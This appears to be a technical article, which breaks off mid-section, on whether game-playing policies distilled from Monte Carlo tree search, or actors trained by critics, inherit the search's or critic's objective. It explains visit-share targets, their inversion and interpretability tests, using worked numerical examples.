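# Whether policies distilled from search inherit the objective of the search

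## Search, distillation and what inheriting an objective would mean

Programs that play board games have long combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores the positions the search reaches (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). Alan Turing proposed this design in a 1952 paper, and IBM's Deep Blue used it to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In a program like Deep Blue, the evaluation function contains the objective, and rewriting that function changes which moves the program plays.

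AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines search with a neural network that learns to reproduce the search's move choices in a single pass. Researchers call this kind of training distillation, in which a network learns to produce directly what a slower procedure computes step by step. An operator can then switch off the search and let the network play alone.

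It is unclear what a distilled network inherits from the search. It might internally estimate how good each outcome would be and use that estimate to choose its moves, or it might have learned only the moves, much as a student can memorize exam answers without learning the subject. The two kinds of network would play alike in familiar positions.

### Policies, values and advantages

Three terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, make the question more precise. A policy maps a position (or, outside games, an observation) to probabilities over moves. The value of a position, written V, is the average final result from that position. The action value, written Q, is the average result of making a particular move and then continuing. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines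 all three terms this way, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives V and Q the same meanings.

Both quantities depend on who makes the later moves. The same rook endgame may be a near-certain win for a grandmaster and an even chance for a beginner, so a position has a single value only relative to the policy that will play it out.

The advantage of a move is its Q minus the position's V, or how much better the move is than the policy's average choice. Suppose results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In a position with V = 0.2, a move with Q = 0.5 has an advantage of 0.3. In a nearly lost position with V = −0.8, a move with Q = −0.5 has the same advantage. A policy only has to rank the moves available in each position, and it could do so correctly in both without representing internally which position is better.

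### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one simulation at a time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. The search stores three numbers for each move in the tree. The prior is the probability the policy network gives the move before the search has tried it. The visit count is the number of simulations that have passed through the move. Q is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations went on to reach.

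A simulation begins at the current position and selects its way down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q + c · prior · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

In this formula, "visits" counts the simulations that have tried the move, "total visits" counts those for all moves from the same position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The Q term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The other term favors moves with a high prior and shrinks as the move's visits accumulate.

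In an invented example of this rule, c = 1 and a position has 100 total visits. The favorite has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and a Q of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.17. An alternative has a prior of 0.05 and only 4 visits, but the latest visit led to a strong continuation and raised its Q to 0.30. It scores 0.30 + 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.40, and the next simulation goes there. If its Q stays high, many more will follow, so a low prior makes the search slower to explore a good move but doesn't rule the move out.

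Selection eventually reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search adds this position to the tree and evaluates it by running the neural network on it once. The network returns priors for the moves available there and a number v, its estimate of the final result. (Earlier MCTS programs usually played the game out to the end with quick, often random, moves; AlphaGo Zero did not.) The search then backs v up along the path to that position. It adds one visit to every move on the path and includes v in each move's average, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

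When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move by visit count, not directly by Q. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature" that controls randomness. At τ = 1, each move's probability equals its share of the visits. As τ approaches zero, the probability of playing the most-visited move approaches 1.

### The AlphaZero training loop

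In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used this search to train the network that guides it. The network has a policy head, which outputs move probabilities, and a value head, which outputs the estimate v. The two share most of their layers (the shared trunk).

Training starts from random weights and repeats a cycle. The program plays games against itself, runs a search of 800 simulations for every move, and draws the move in proportion to visits. Random noise in the priors at the top of the tree keeps the games varied. At the end of a game, the rules supply a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two labels: the search target π, which is the share of visits that each move received, and the result z. Training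 adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

The squared term pulls the value head towards the actual result. The sum over all moves a pulls the policy head's probabilities p towards the search target. The updated network makes the next searches stronger, which in turn provide better targets. DeepMind's chess run took nine hours and 44 million games.

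The policy head's label therefore contains neither the result of the game nor any Q-values. The Q-values influence the label indirectly, because they steer the visits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the visit shares approximate a compromise between Q and the prior. Some of this influence appears to reach the imitator. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to imitate a 10,000-simulation search in the board game Hex, using either the search's chosen move or the full visit shares as the target. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network that learned from visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points (a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four). This is probably because visit shares penalize a mistake less when two moves are close in strength,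 which shifts the network's accuracy towards the decisions that matter.

When the policy and value heads share a trunk, training on game results also changes the layers from which the policy head computes its moves. In AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues found that merging separate policy and value networks into one slightly lowered the accuracy of move prediction but added around 600 Elo points to the full program. They attribute the gain partly to efficiency, but more to a common representation that serves both purposes. If researchers find value information in such a trunk, it could come entirely from training the value head rather than from imitating search. The first Hex networks of Anthony and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they learned a policy and no value.

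### Which objective?

When people ask whether the policy inherits "the objective" of the search, they could mean winning, the value head's estimate, or whatever the search visits. These usually agree, so it is easy to overlook that they can differ.

The designers care about winning, but the training signal differs slightly even from that. AlphaZero's training counts a draw as 0, so it treats a guaranteed draw as equal to an even chance of winning or losing. It also scores chess games that exceed a maximum length as draws. AlphaGo Zero learned Go under Tromp-Taylor scoring but played its tournament games under Chinese rules.

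In most positions, however, the search has no access to the real result. As the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the search uses the learned value at the edge of the tree when playing to the end would take too much computation. This estimate may be inaccurate, especially for positions that seldom arise in self-play. Even an accurate estimate depends on who is playing. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, describe v as the expected outcome under AlphaZero's current policy. An unsound sacrifice can thus have a high value as long as neither side in self-play finds the refutation. Trudeau and Bowling add that searching improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

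Real results correct the estimate in two ways. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero scores it by the rules, so near checkmate the averages in the tree are based partly on actual outcomes. The value head also learns from the results of finished games, but this second correction is not universal. The same overview defines the value head's training target as the search's own value instead of the game result. With that target, estimates depend on earlier estimates except where the search reaches the end of a game.

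The policy head is trained to match the search's visit shares, which lag behind Q. After the search finds a strong line, it may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it. In the example above, if the search had stopped at 100 visits, the policy head's target would have put 80% on the worse move and 4% on the better one. AlphaZero also averages the evaluations of all the positions it has visited below a move, whereas Deep Blue and similar programs assumed the best reply at every turn. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging lets errors in the value estimates cancel. But it can also undervalue a move that works only with one precise follow-up, until the search has concentrated on that follow-up.

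The objective that a policy could inherit from its search is therefore best understood as the learned estimate of the result, corrected by real results where the tree reaches the end of a game. This estimate approximates winning, and it reaches the policy head as visit shares. A lost game is weak evidence against inheritance, because even a policy that had fully inherited the search's objective would lose where the value head is wrong.

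### Actors and critics

Actor-critic reinforcement learning, another common way to train a policy, uses a learned evaluator instead of search. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS applications, characterizes it as learning a policy and a value function together. The actor network chooses actions, and the critic network estimates the return, the total reward still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turned out worse. This difference is the action's estimated advantage. AlphaZero's policy head learns to copy a better distribution of moves, whereas the actor receives only corrections to actions it has already taken. Engineers can discard the critic after training, just as they can switch off a search, so the same question arises about what remains in the actor.

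### Four meanings of "inherits the objective"

The phrase covers at least four claims, and they call for different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the policy has only cached the search's outputs, meaning that it maps positions to moves that served the objective without representing how good the outcomes are. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a search plans from one position and learns nothing that carries over to others, while a neural network generalizes. A cached policy could generalize through patterns, such as recapturing a piece or castling early, that involve no estimate of the result. If a network matches the search's moves in new positions, it has learned at least the outputs. Showing that it has learned *only* the outputs is harder, because the evidence is a failure to find a representation of value inside the network, and a convincing discovery of one would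 count against the claim.

A stronger claim is that the policy encodes the objective, meaning that researchers can read value from its activations (the numbers its layers compute when choosing a move). They usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a quantity from activations. They might record one layer's activations on thousands of positions, fit a linear function that predicts the search's value from them, and test it on new positions.

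A high score on such a test can mislead. Some quantities, such as the balance of material in chess, are easy to compute from the board itself, and a flexible probe may do the computation that researchers then credit to the network. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used the input as their baseline and treated an improvement over it as a sign that the network was computing something relevant. They also cite earlier work on a different technique, which highlights the input features that matter to a prediction. In that work, the explanations looked the same for trained and untrained networks.

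A probe for value supports the encoding claim if it beats both controls. Failing to beat them counts against the claim, though a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. If the probe succeeds in a trunk shared by the policy and value heads, training the value head may have put the information there, so probes on the policy head's own layers, or on networks without a value head, are more informative.

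Information can also sit in a network without affecting what it does, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. To show that a policy *uses* the objective, meaning that it chooses moves through its internal estimate of value, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. For example, two chess positions might be nearly identical, except that a certain capture wins in the first and fails to a distant defender in the second. If copying the suspected value information from the second position into the first makes the capture less likely, the choice depends on what they copied. In ablation, researchers replace some of the activations with zero or with their average over many positions, and measure what the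 network can no longer do.

Either intervention can disturb play merely by damaging the network, so researchers need to compare it with random changes of similar size. The claim gains support if lowering the internal estimate for one move's outcome shifts probability from that move towards the next best, and a larger change shifts more. If researchers erase the value information so thoroughly that no probe can recover it, and the moves stay the same, then the policy was not using that information to choose them.

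The remaining claim about behavior is that the policy's moves continue to serve the objective in positions unlike those in training. Choosing moves with an internal estimate does not guarantee this, because the estimate may be badly wrong in unfamiliar positions. Nor is such an estimate necessary, since cached patterns may happen to carry over. One test is to give the network positions that self-play rarely produces and check its moves against the rules of the game or a much deeper search. Such positions are not hard to find. Trudeau and Bowling note that AlphaZero's training games always begin from the initial position and sample moves at random only in the opening stages, which limits the range of positions in the network's training data.

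Good moves in such positions are evidence that the policy inherited the search's objective, while bad moves are harder to interpret. If the full search also goes wrong there, the policy may have inherited the search's objective along with its errors. The evidence against inheritance is stronger when the search, guided by the same network, finds the winning move but the policy alone puts most of its probability on another. Even then, the policy could have the same objective but too little computation to find the move, since a single pass through the network does far less computation than 800 simulations.

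## What the search's training targets contain

AlphaZero's policy head is trained on visit shares, not on Q-values, but the visit shares still carry much of the search's evaluation. Given a search's prior and the target it produced, one can calculate how much better the search rated each move than every other move, but not how good the position was overall. As training repeats, the final policy comes to show which moves are best, but not by how much.

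### Visit shares as the answer to an optimization problem

Suppose a designer wants a new move distribution, y, that favors moves with high Q-values but stays reasonably close to the prior. One way to express this is to choose the y that maximizes

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(prior, y)

The sum is the average Q of a move drawn from y. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence here is Σ prior(a) log(prior(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y matches the prior and grows without limit as y's probability for any move the prior includes approaches zero. λ sets how heavily y is penalized for moving away from the prior.

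At the best y, shifting a little probability from one move to another brings no gain, so every move must have the same marginal return. If α stands for that common return, differentiating the objective gives, for every move a,

Q(a) + λ · prior(a)/y(a) = α

Rearranging this equation gives the solution:

target(a) = λ · prior(a) / (α − Q(a))

The constant α is larger than every Q and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find it quickly because the sum of the probabilities falls steadily as α rises.

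*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that AlphaZero's search approximates this solution, although its designers wrote the selection rule by hand and for other reasons. Let N be the number of simulations so far and |A| the number of legal moves. Define a move's visit share as (1 + visits)/(|A| + N), where the extra visit per move avoids division by zero, and set λ to c√N/(|A| + N). The score that AlphaZero uses to select moves, Q + c · prior · √N/(1 + visits), then becomes

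Q + λ · prior / (visit share)

This is the left-hand side of the condition above, with the visit share in place of y. Each simulation visits the move with the highest score and lowers that score, so the scores get closer together as the search continues. Frankston and Howard point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) that the exact solution is essentially the policy that makes all these scores equal.

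Visit shares approximate the exact solution fairly closely. If that solution stayed fixed during the search, each move's visit share would end up within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of it, or about 4 percentage points for 35 legal moves and 800 simulations. In practice the Q-values keep changing, and the visit shares take time to adjust. The weight λ on staying close to the prior falls roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so larger searches rely more on Q and less on the prior.

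An experiment on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* suggests that the difference between visit shares and the exact solution matters when the search runs few simulations. With 5 simulations per move, most of the improvement over the standard algorithm came from training on the exact solution instead of visit shares. With 50, the change of training target made no noticeable difference. AlphaZero's 800 simulations in a typical chess position are more per available action than 50 simulations in Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, so AlphaZero's visit shares are probably close to the exact solution most of the time.

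### Recovering the search's evaluation

The solution can also be run backwards:

Q(a) = α − λ · prior(a)/target(a)

Consider an invented position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The prior is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the Q-values are (0, 0.2, 0.5), and λ = 0.1, so the prior favors the worst move. The probabilities add up to 1 when

0.06/α + 0.03/(α − 0.2) + 0.01/(α − 0.5) = 1

which gives α ≈ 0.513 and a target of about (0.117, 0.096, 0.787). An actual search would land in the same place. With c = 1, λ is about 0.1 after 94 simulations. If the Q-values were fixed from the start, AlphaZero's selection rule would by then have visited the moves 11, 9 and 74 times, and these shares match the exact solution to three decimal places.

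Dividing λ · prior by the target for each move gives the distance between that move's Q and α, which is about 0.513 for A, 0.313 for B and 0.013 for C. Subtracting these distances from one another recovers the evaluation, showing that C is better than A by 0.5 and better than B by 0.3, as in the original Q-values.

This requires both distributions. B is the better move, but the target gives A a higher probability because A's prior was twice B's. The gaps determine the advantages. The average Q under the prior is 0.11, so the advantages are −0.11, +0.09 and +0.39.

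The calculation can't recover α. If every Q rises by 0.3, to (0.3, 0.5, 0.8), α also rises by 0.3, to about 0.813. Each difference α − Q(a) stays the same, so the policy head's target does too, even though the average Q has gone from 0.11 to 0.41, or from a roughly even position to a clearly favorable one. The only remaining clue to the absolute values is that results lie between −1 and +1, so if two moves differ by 0.5, the better one must be worth at least −0.5.

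Training on these targets alone therefore does not penalize a network for failing to represent who is winning. If a probe finds the level of value in such a network, the network computed it as a by-product, perhaps because it helps estimate the gaps. AlphaZero's network differs because its value head trains the shared trunk on this quantity.

Some programs discard more information about the Q-values. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, rescales the Q-values in its tree to run from 0 to 1 before it applies the selection rule. Inverting its targets therefore gives each gap between Q-values only as a fraction of the range of values the search encountered. Small simulation budgets also make the recovered Q-values less precise. With 5 simulations, visit shares come in steps of 20%, and the targets contain almost no information about the Q-value of an unvisited move.

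A further obstacle, on the network's side, is that a training example contains the position, the target and the result of the game, but not the prior that the search used. Programs also train on games from earlier versions of the network. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained the Go program KataGo on a moving window of recent data that grew to about 22 million samples. Training adjusts the weights according to the difference between the network's *current* probabilities and the target. These two match the pair in the calculation only if the network has changed little since the search.

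### What repetition erases

The gaps are visible while the target differs from the prior, but training is meant to remove that difference. Suppose the network in the example copies its target perfectly and the search runs again with the same Q-values and λ. The next target is about (0.020, 0.025, 0.955), and the one after is (0.003, 0.006, 0.990). B overtakes A in the second round, so the ranking now agrees with the Q-values, but the probabilities of both moves are shrinking toward zero.

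In each round, the formula multiplies a move's probability by λ/(α − Q(a)). Once C has almost all the probability, this factor is close to λ/(λ + gap), where the gap is how far the move's Q is below C's. A's probability then shrinks to about a sixth of its previous value each round, and B's to about a quarter. Any move worse than C eventually approaches zero, and a smaller gap only slows this down. A move 0.05 worse than C, for example, would keep two-thirds of its probability each round.

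Once the prior and the target coincide, their ratio is 1 for every move still in use, so all of these moves have the same Q, α − λ. Any differences in their probabilities don't reflect differences in value. If two moves are equally good, each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so a 70–30 split between them would only preserve their starting ratio.

A policy that puts 99.9% on one move could thus have come from a position in which every other move loses immediately, or from a quiet opening in which the alternatives are slightly worse. (An actor trained with a permanent bonus for randomness does preserve the gaps in value between moves in its final policy.) Real training runs stop short of this end point. The Q-values change as the network improves, and no network copies its targets perfectly, so some information about the size of the gaps probably remains in the probabilities.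 But the probabilities depend on both how bad the other moves are and how far training has progressed, and these effects are hard to separate from the policy alone.

### Targets other than visit shares

A simpler option is to train on one chosen move. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Seify and Buro, 2020) does this for SameGame, a single-player puzzle about clearing groups of colored tiles. Its target gives probability 1 to the move with the highest value and 0 to all others. Two-player programs usually choose the most-visited move instead, since a high value based on few simulations may be an overestimate. SameGame has no opponent, so the player can certainly achieve any score that a simulation has reached. In the example above, this target would be (0, 0, 1), even if C were better than B by only 0.01.

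*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduces a training target for searches too small to visit every move. Such searches can make a policy worse. In one of the paper's examples, three moves have Q-values of (0, 0, 1) and priors of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A search that tries only the two most probable moves will choose a move worth 0, while sampling a move from the prior would earn 0.2 on average. The paper's variant instead selects the moves to search by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the priors.

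For training, they first "complete" the Q-values by assigning each unvisited move an estimate of the position's value, which amounts to an advantage of zero. The target is then proportional to

prior(a) · exp(σ(Q(a)))

where σ is an increasing function, in practice a multiplication by some scale. With a scale of 10, which is comparable to λ = 0.1, the target in the three-move example is (0.034, 0.126, 0.840). Here the gaps appear in the logarithm of target divided by prior. This is about 2.13 for C and −2.87 for A, and the difference of 5.0 is ten times the gap in Q. As Danihelka and colleagues note, adding a constant to every score leaves this kind of target unchanged, so it loses the level of value just as visit shares do.

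Whether the target preserves the gaps in practice depends on the scale. In the board-game experiments, the scale was 50 plus the number of visits to the most-visited move. If C had 74 visits, the scale would be 124 and B's share of the target would be around 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, making the target practically the same as a single-move label. Many single-move labels together can hold more information than each does alone. If the Gumbel search visits every move and its Q-values are accurate, the move it chooses is a random draw from the distribution above, so the labels from many searches of the same position would average out to the full target.

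Frankston and Howard use the exact solution itself as the target, in an algorithm they call RMCTS. At each position in the tree, RMCTS divides the simulations among the moves according to the prior, instead of steering them towards promising moves. It then works from the ends of the tree back to the root, calculating the exact solution at every position. In their toy game, going left ends the game with 1 point, and going right leads to a choice between −3 and 2. With even priors and 1,003 simulations, each side receives 501, so the visit shares contain no information about which move is better. At the later choice, the exact solution puts 99.6% of the probability on the better option, which makes going right worth about 1.98. The exact solution at the root then puts 98.4% on going right.

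In tests on Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, networks trained this way reportedly matched those trained with the usual search in about a third of the training time. The speedup comes from processing positions in large batches, not from a more informative target. Still, the matching performance suggests that a policy can learn equally well when visits affect its target only through λ.

The targets compare as follows for the three-move example.

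| Target | Moves A, B, C | Gaps in Q recoverable with the prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Visit shares, 94 simulations | 0.117, 0.096, 0.787 | Approximately, for visited moves |
| Exact solution | 0.117, 0.096, 0.787 | Yes |
| Softmax over completed Q-values, scale 10 | 0.034, 0.126, 0.840 | Yes, for visited moves |
| Single best move | 0, 0, 1 | No, only which move is best |

None of them allows anyone to recover the level of value.

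### What visit shares contain besides value

Visit shares also reflect factors other than how good a move is, including the network's prior. Wu observes that if all moves have equal values, the search distributes its simulations roughly in proportion to the prior, so the network gets roughly its own prediction back as a label. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever a search is small. Wu reports that with too few simulations, the search usually stays too close to the prior for the policy to improve. KataGo therefore trains only on positions where it ran a full search of 600 to 1,000 simulations, although it plays most of its training moves after a quick search of 100 to 200.

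The number of simulations affects the training target even when the prior is uniform. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. The search keeps visiting the worse machine, and that machine's share of the visits falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. With c = 1, the formula for the exact solution gives the worse machine about 8% of the visits after 200 simulations and 0.9% after 20,000. A network trained on the smaller search would learn to choose it about nine times as often as one trained on the larger search.

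The targets also reflect random noise that AlphaZero adds to the prior at the root, which helps the search discover unexpected moves. KataGo does the same, and noise makes up a quarter of its mixed prior. Suppose that a network gives 99% to a strong move with Q = 0.5 and 1% to a weak move with Q = 0, and that λ = 0.1. Without noise, the target for the weak move would be about 0.2%. If the noise happens to put 40% of its weight on the weak move, the move's mixed prior rises to almost 11% and its target to 1.8%. Training then raises the weak move's probability above the original 1%, even though the search evaluated the move correctly. Danihelka and colleagues note more generally that adding noise to an optimal policy can make it worse.

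Noise does make it easier to read values from a finished policy. It keeps returning a little probability to moves that repeated training would otherwise eliminate, and better moves end up with more of it. As a rough calculation, suppose a quarter of the prior in the three-move example is noise, spread evenly over the moves. Repeated training then settles near (0.016, 0.027, 0.957) instead of (0, 0, 1), so B still visibly ranks above A. In a larger search, λ is smaller, which also makes the gap between A and B smaller.

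The most important difference, however, is between a move that is good and one that is worth searching. Suppose a type of sacrifice wins in one position out of five and loses in the other four, while a quiet alternative draws. The network can't tell these positions apart, but the search can, and it gives the sacrifice 90% of its visits when it works and 3% when it fails. The network learns the average, about 20%.

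A 20% probability for the sacrifice is a sensible prior because it ensures that the search will check the move and play it when it works. But it is a badly misleading evaluation, since the sacrifice's average result is −0.6, compared with 0 for the quiet move. A program that sampled its moves from this policy without a search would play the sacrifice in one game out of five and usually lose those games. The inversion formula holds for each position separately, but not for a network's average over positions that it can't distinguish.

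Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, object to visit-share targets on related grounds. They argue that tree search explores by design, so a policy that imitates its visits will probably learn to explore too. They wanted policies from which people could extract readable strategies, and exploratory moves would distract from those. They instead consider a game in which the policy chooses one move and the search chooses all the others. Training raises the average value of the policy's choice, using the search's value estimates instead of its visits. In the example of the sacrifice, the values are −0.6 and 0, so the policy would learn to play the quiet move. It would still not learn the absolute level of the values, since adding the same constant to every estimate leaves the update unchanged.

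The comparison of the two kinds of training covered nine board games, one of them at two board sizes. Playing without search, the value-trained policies were at least as strong as the visit-trained ones in every game and much stronger in several. They also concentrated their probability on fewer moves. The visit-trained policies often spread their probability more widely than the search they were imitating, as one would expect if they were averaging over positions they couldn't distinguish. The policies were linear functions of board features, trained on only 200 games of self-play, so a deep network might show a smaller effect.

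When Soemers and colleagues used the policies to play out games inside a search, however, the visit-trained ones often proved slightly more useful. In Gomoku (five in a row), a search with visit-trained play-outs won 28% of its games against a standard search, compared with 18% for value-trained play-outs. The researchers suggest that a more balanced policy may give less biased evaluations. A policy's strength on its own is evidently different from its usefulness to a search, which is what AlphaZero's training loop depends on.

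KataGo keeps visit shares as training targets but first corrects them for extra visits that it forces the search to make. Wu noticed that even when noise led the search to try a good move, a poor initial evaluation could stop it from exploring that move further. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of simulations to every root move that has received at least one. Wu calls these forced playouts. The minimum is √(2 · prior · N), where N is the total number of simulations, or about 8 for a move with a 5% prior in a search of 600 simulations. Most moves tried because of noise are bad, and without the correction the policy would learn to predict their extra visits.

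KataGo applies the correction, policy target pruning, after the search. It subtracts up to the forced number of visits from each move except the most-visited one, but stops before the move's selection score would reach the most-visited move's. Subtracting visits raises a move's score, so a good move soon reaches this limit and keeps most of its visits, while a bad one loses them. KataGo then drops any move left with a single visit. Since equal scores define the exact solution, pruning tends to bring the target closer to it.

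In training runs of about two days, KataGo reached a rating of 1329 Elo with forced playouts and pruning and 1276 without them. The run without them needed roughly 1.25 times as much computation to reach 1276 as the run with them. Wu removed both features together, so the comparison doesn't show how much pruning alone contributed. Pruning visibly reduces the probability the policy puts on many bad moves near the edges of the board. Without pruning, the small probabilities that noise leaves on such moves would carry some information about the gaps between moves, so a policy trained on pruned targets may be stronger but reveal less about how poorly the alternatives scored in the search.

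## What a critic passes to the actor it trains

A critic estimates returns, but the actor receives those estimates only as corrections to its behavior. Like AlphaZero's visit shares, the corrections reflect how actions compare with one another and omit how good the situation is overall. The algorithm determines how much of the comparison the trained actor retains.

### The advantage as a correction

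Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most common actor-critic algorithms, is a policy gradient method. Such methods repeatedly adjust the actor's weights in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, give this direction as the average, over the states and actions the actor encounters, of

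Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the actor's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Q sets the size of the change.

Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from Q first. The baseline is a number b(s) that may depend on the state but not on the action, and the usual choice is the critic's estimate of V, which turns Q into the advantage. The subtraction makes no difference to the average update. In any state, it contributes b(s) multiplied by

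Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 for any weights.

Suppose an actor has two equally likely actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8, and a single weight w that sets its preference for the first. As w increases, the log-probabilities of the two actions change at rates of +0.5 and −0.5. Without a baseline, sampling the first action changes w by +0.5 and sampling the second changes it by −0.4 (times a small step size), for an average of +0.05. If both Q-values were higher by 10, the changes would be +5.5 and −5.4, and the average would still be +0.05. Subtracting the baseline V = 0.9 from the original Q-values makes both changes +0.05. Engineers use a baseline because it removes this noise between samples.

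An actor therefore receives the same average update in a hopeless state as in an excellent one if the advantages are the same. This signal doesn't directly reward the actor for representing V.

The critic's value estimates do influence the actor by another route. PPO usually estimates the advantage before the full return is known, using the critic's values for later states. The simplest version of the estimate is

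reward + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

where γ is a discount factor, typically just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. The last term is a baseline and cancels. V(next state) depends on the action, so it doesn't cancel, and if the critic overrates a dead end, training will push the actor towards it. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, find that the critic does bias the actor's updates in practice. Some changes to its training improve its predictions but may keep the actor from reaching the best policy.

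PPO also limits how much the actor can change in response to one batch of experience. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction in the direction of its advantage, that sample stops contributing to the update, so a very large advantage has less effect than its size would suggest.

An actor may not need V. Garcin and colleagues describe an assembly-line inspector who accepts or rejects each part and earns a reward for each correct decision. A perfect inspector can expect ten rewards with ten parts left and one reward with one part left, but the right decision about the current part doesn't depend on how many are left. The most compact representation that supports perfect decisions therefore has just two states, "accept" and "reject," and contains no information about the return.

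Some training setups supply this information anyway, either through layers that the actor shares with the critic, as in AlphaZero's trunk, or by design. Phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, periodically trains the actor's own representation to predict returns, even when the critic is a separate network. (Researchers have also measured value information in actors with separate critics.)

### Following the slope of Q

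In some tasks, actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on a robot's joint. The actor can then output a single action, written μ(s), instead of probabilities. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2014) shows that the direction of improvement for such an actor is the average gradient of Q. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used this result to train deep networks on more than 20 simulated physics tasks. Their algorithm is known as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) writes its actor update as the average of

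∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇μ(s), with the first gradient taken at a = μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of Q, or how much the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly. The second describes how the actor's weights affect its action. Multiplying them gives the change in weights that moves the action toward a higher estimate from the critic.

For example, suppose the critic's estimate in some state is Q = 5 − (a − 0.3)². If the actor outputs 0, the slope is +0.6, so training raises the output. The slope shrinks as the action approaches 0.3 and is zero there. Replacing 5 with −5 would lower the estimate for every action by 10 without changing any slope. Multiplying the squared term by ten would make the estimate fall ten times as much for any given error, but the actor would still settle at 0.3. The trained actor therefore shows which action has the highest estimate, but not how high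 that estimate is or how much lower the estimates for other actions are.

The slope also describes Q only near the actor's current action. If Q has a second, higher peak at a = 2, an actor at 0.3 receives a slope of zero and no indication of the other peak. *ACE* (2018) describes the deterministic actor as an approximation to the action with the highest Q, and notes that DDPG has no guarantee of improving the policy at each step. The actor may also inherit the critic's errors by settling on an action whose value the critic overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* lists overestimated values among DDPG's weaknesses.

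### When probabilities encode advantages

Entropy-regularized methods add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the actor spreads its probability over the actions. A temperature, α, sets how much the bonus counts relative to the reward. The best known of these methods, *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), trains the actor to match, in each state, a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) writes this distribution with the temperature explicit.

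An actor that matches this distribution exactly satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses the same relation between the optimal policy and its values. Here V is a "soft" value, the average Q plus α times the entropy, and Q includes future entropy bonuses. Apart from these entropy terms, Q − V is the advantage, so the actor's log-probabilities are its advantages divided by the temperature α.

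With Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8 and a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities of the two actions are proportional to e¹⁰ and e⁸, which makes them about 0.88 and 0.12. The soft value is about 1.013. Subtracting it from each Q-value and dividing by the temperature gives the logarithm of that action's probability, which is (1.0 − 1.013)/0.1 ≈ −0.13 for the first action and (0.8 − 1.013)/0.1 ≈ −2.13 for the second.

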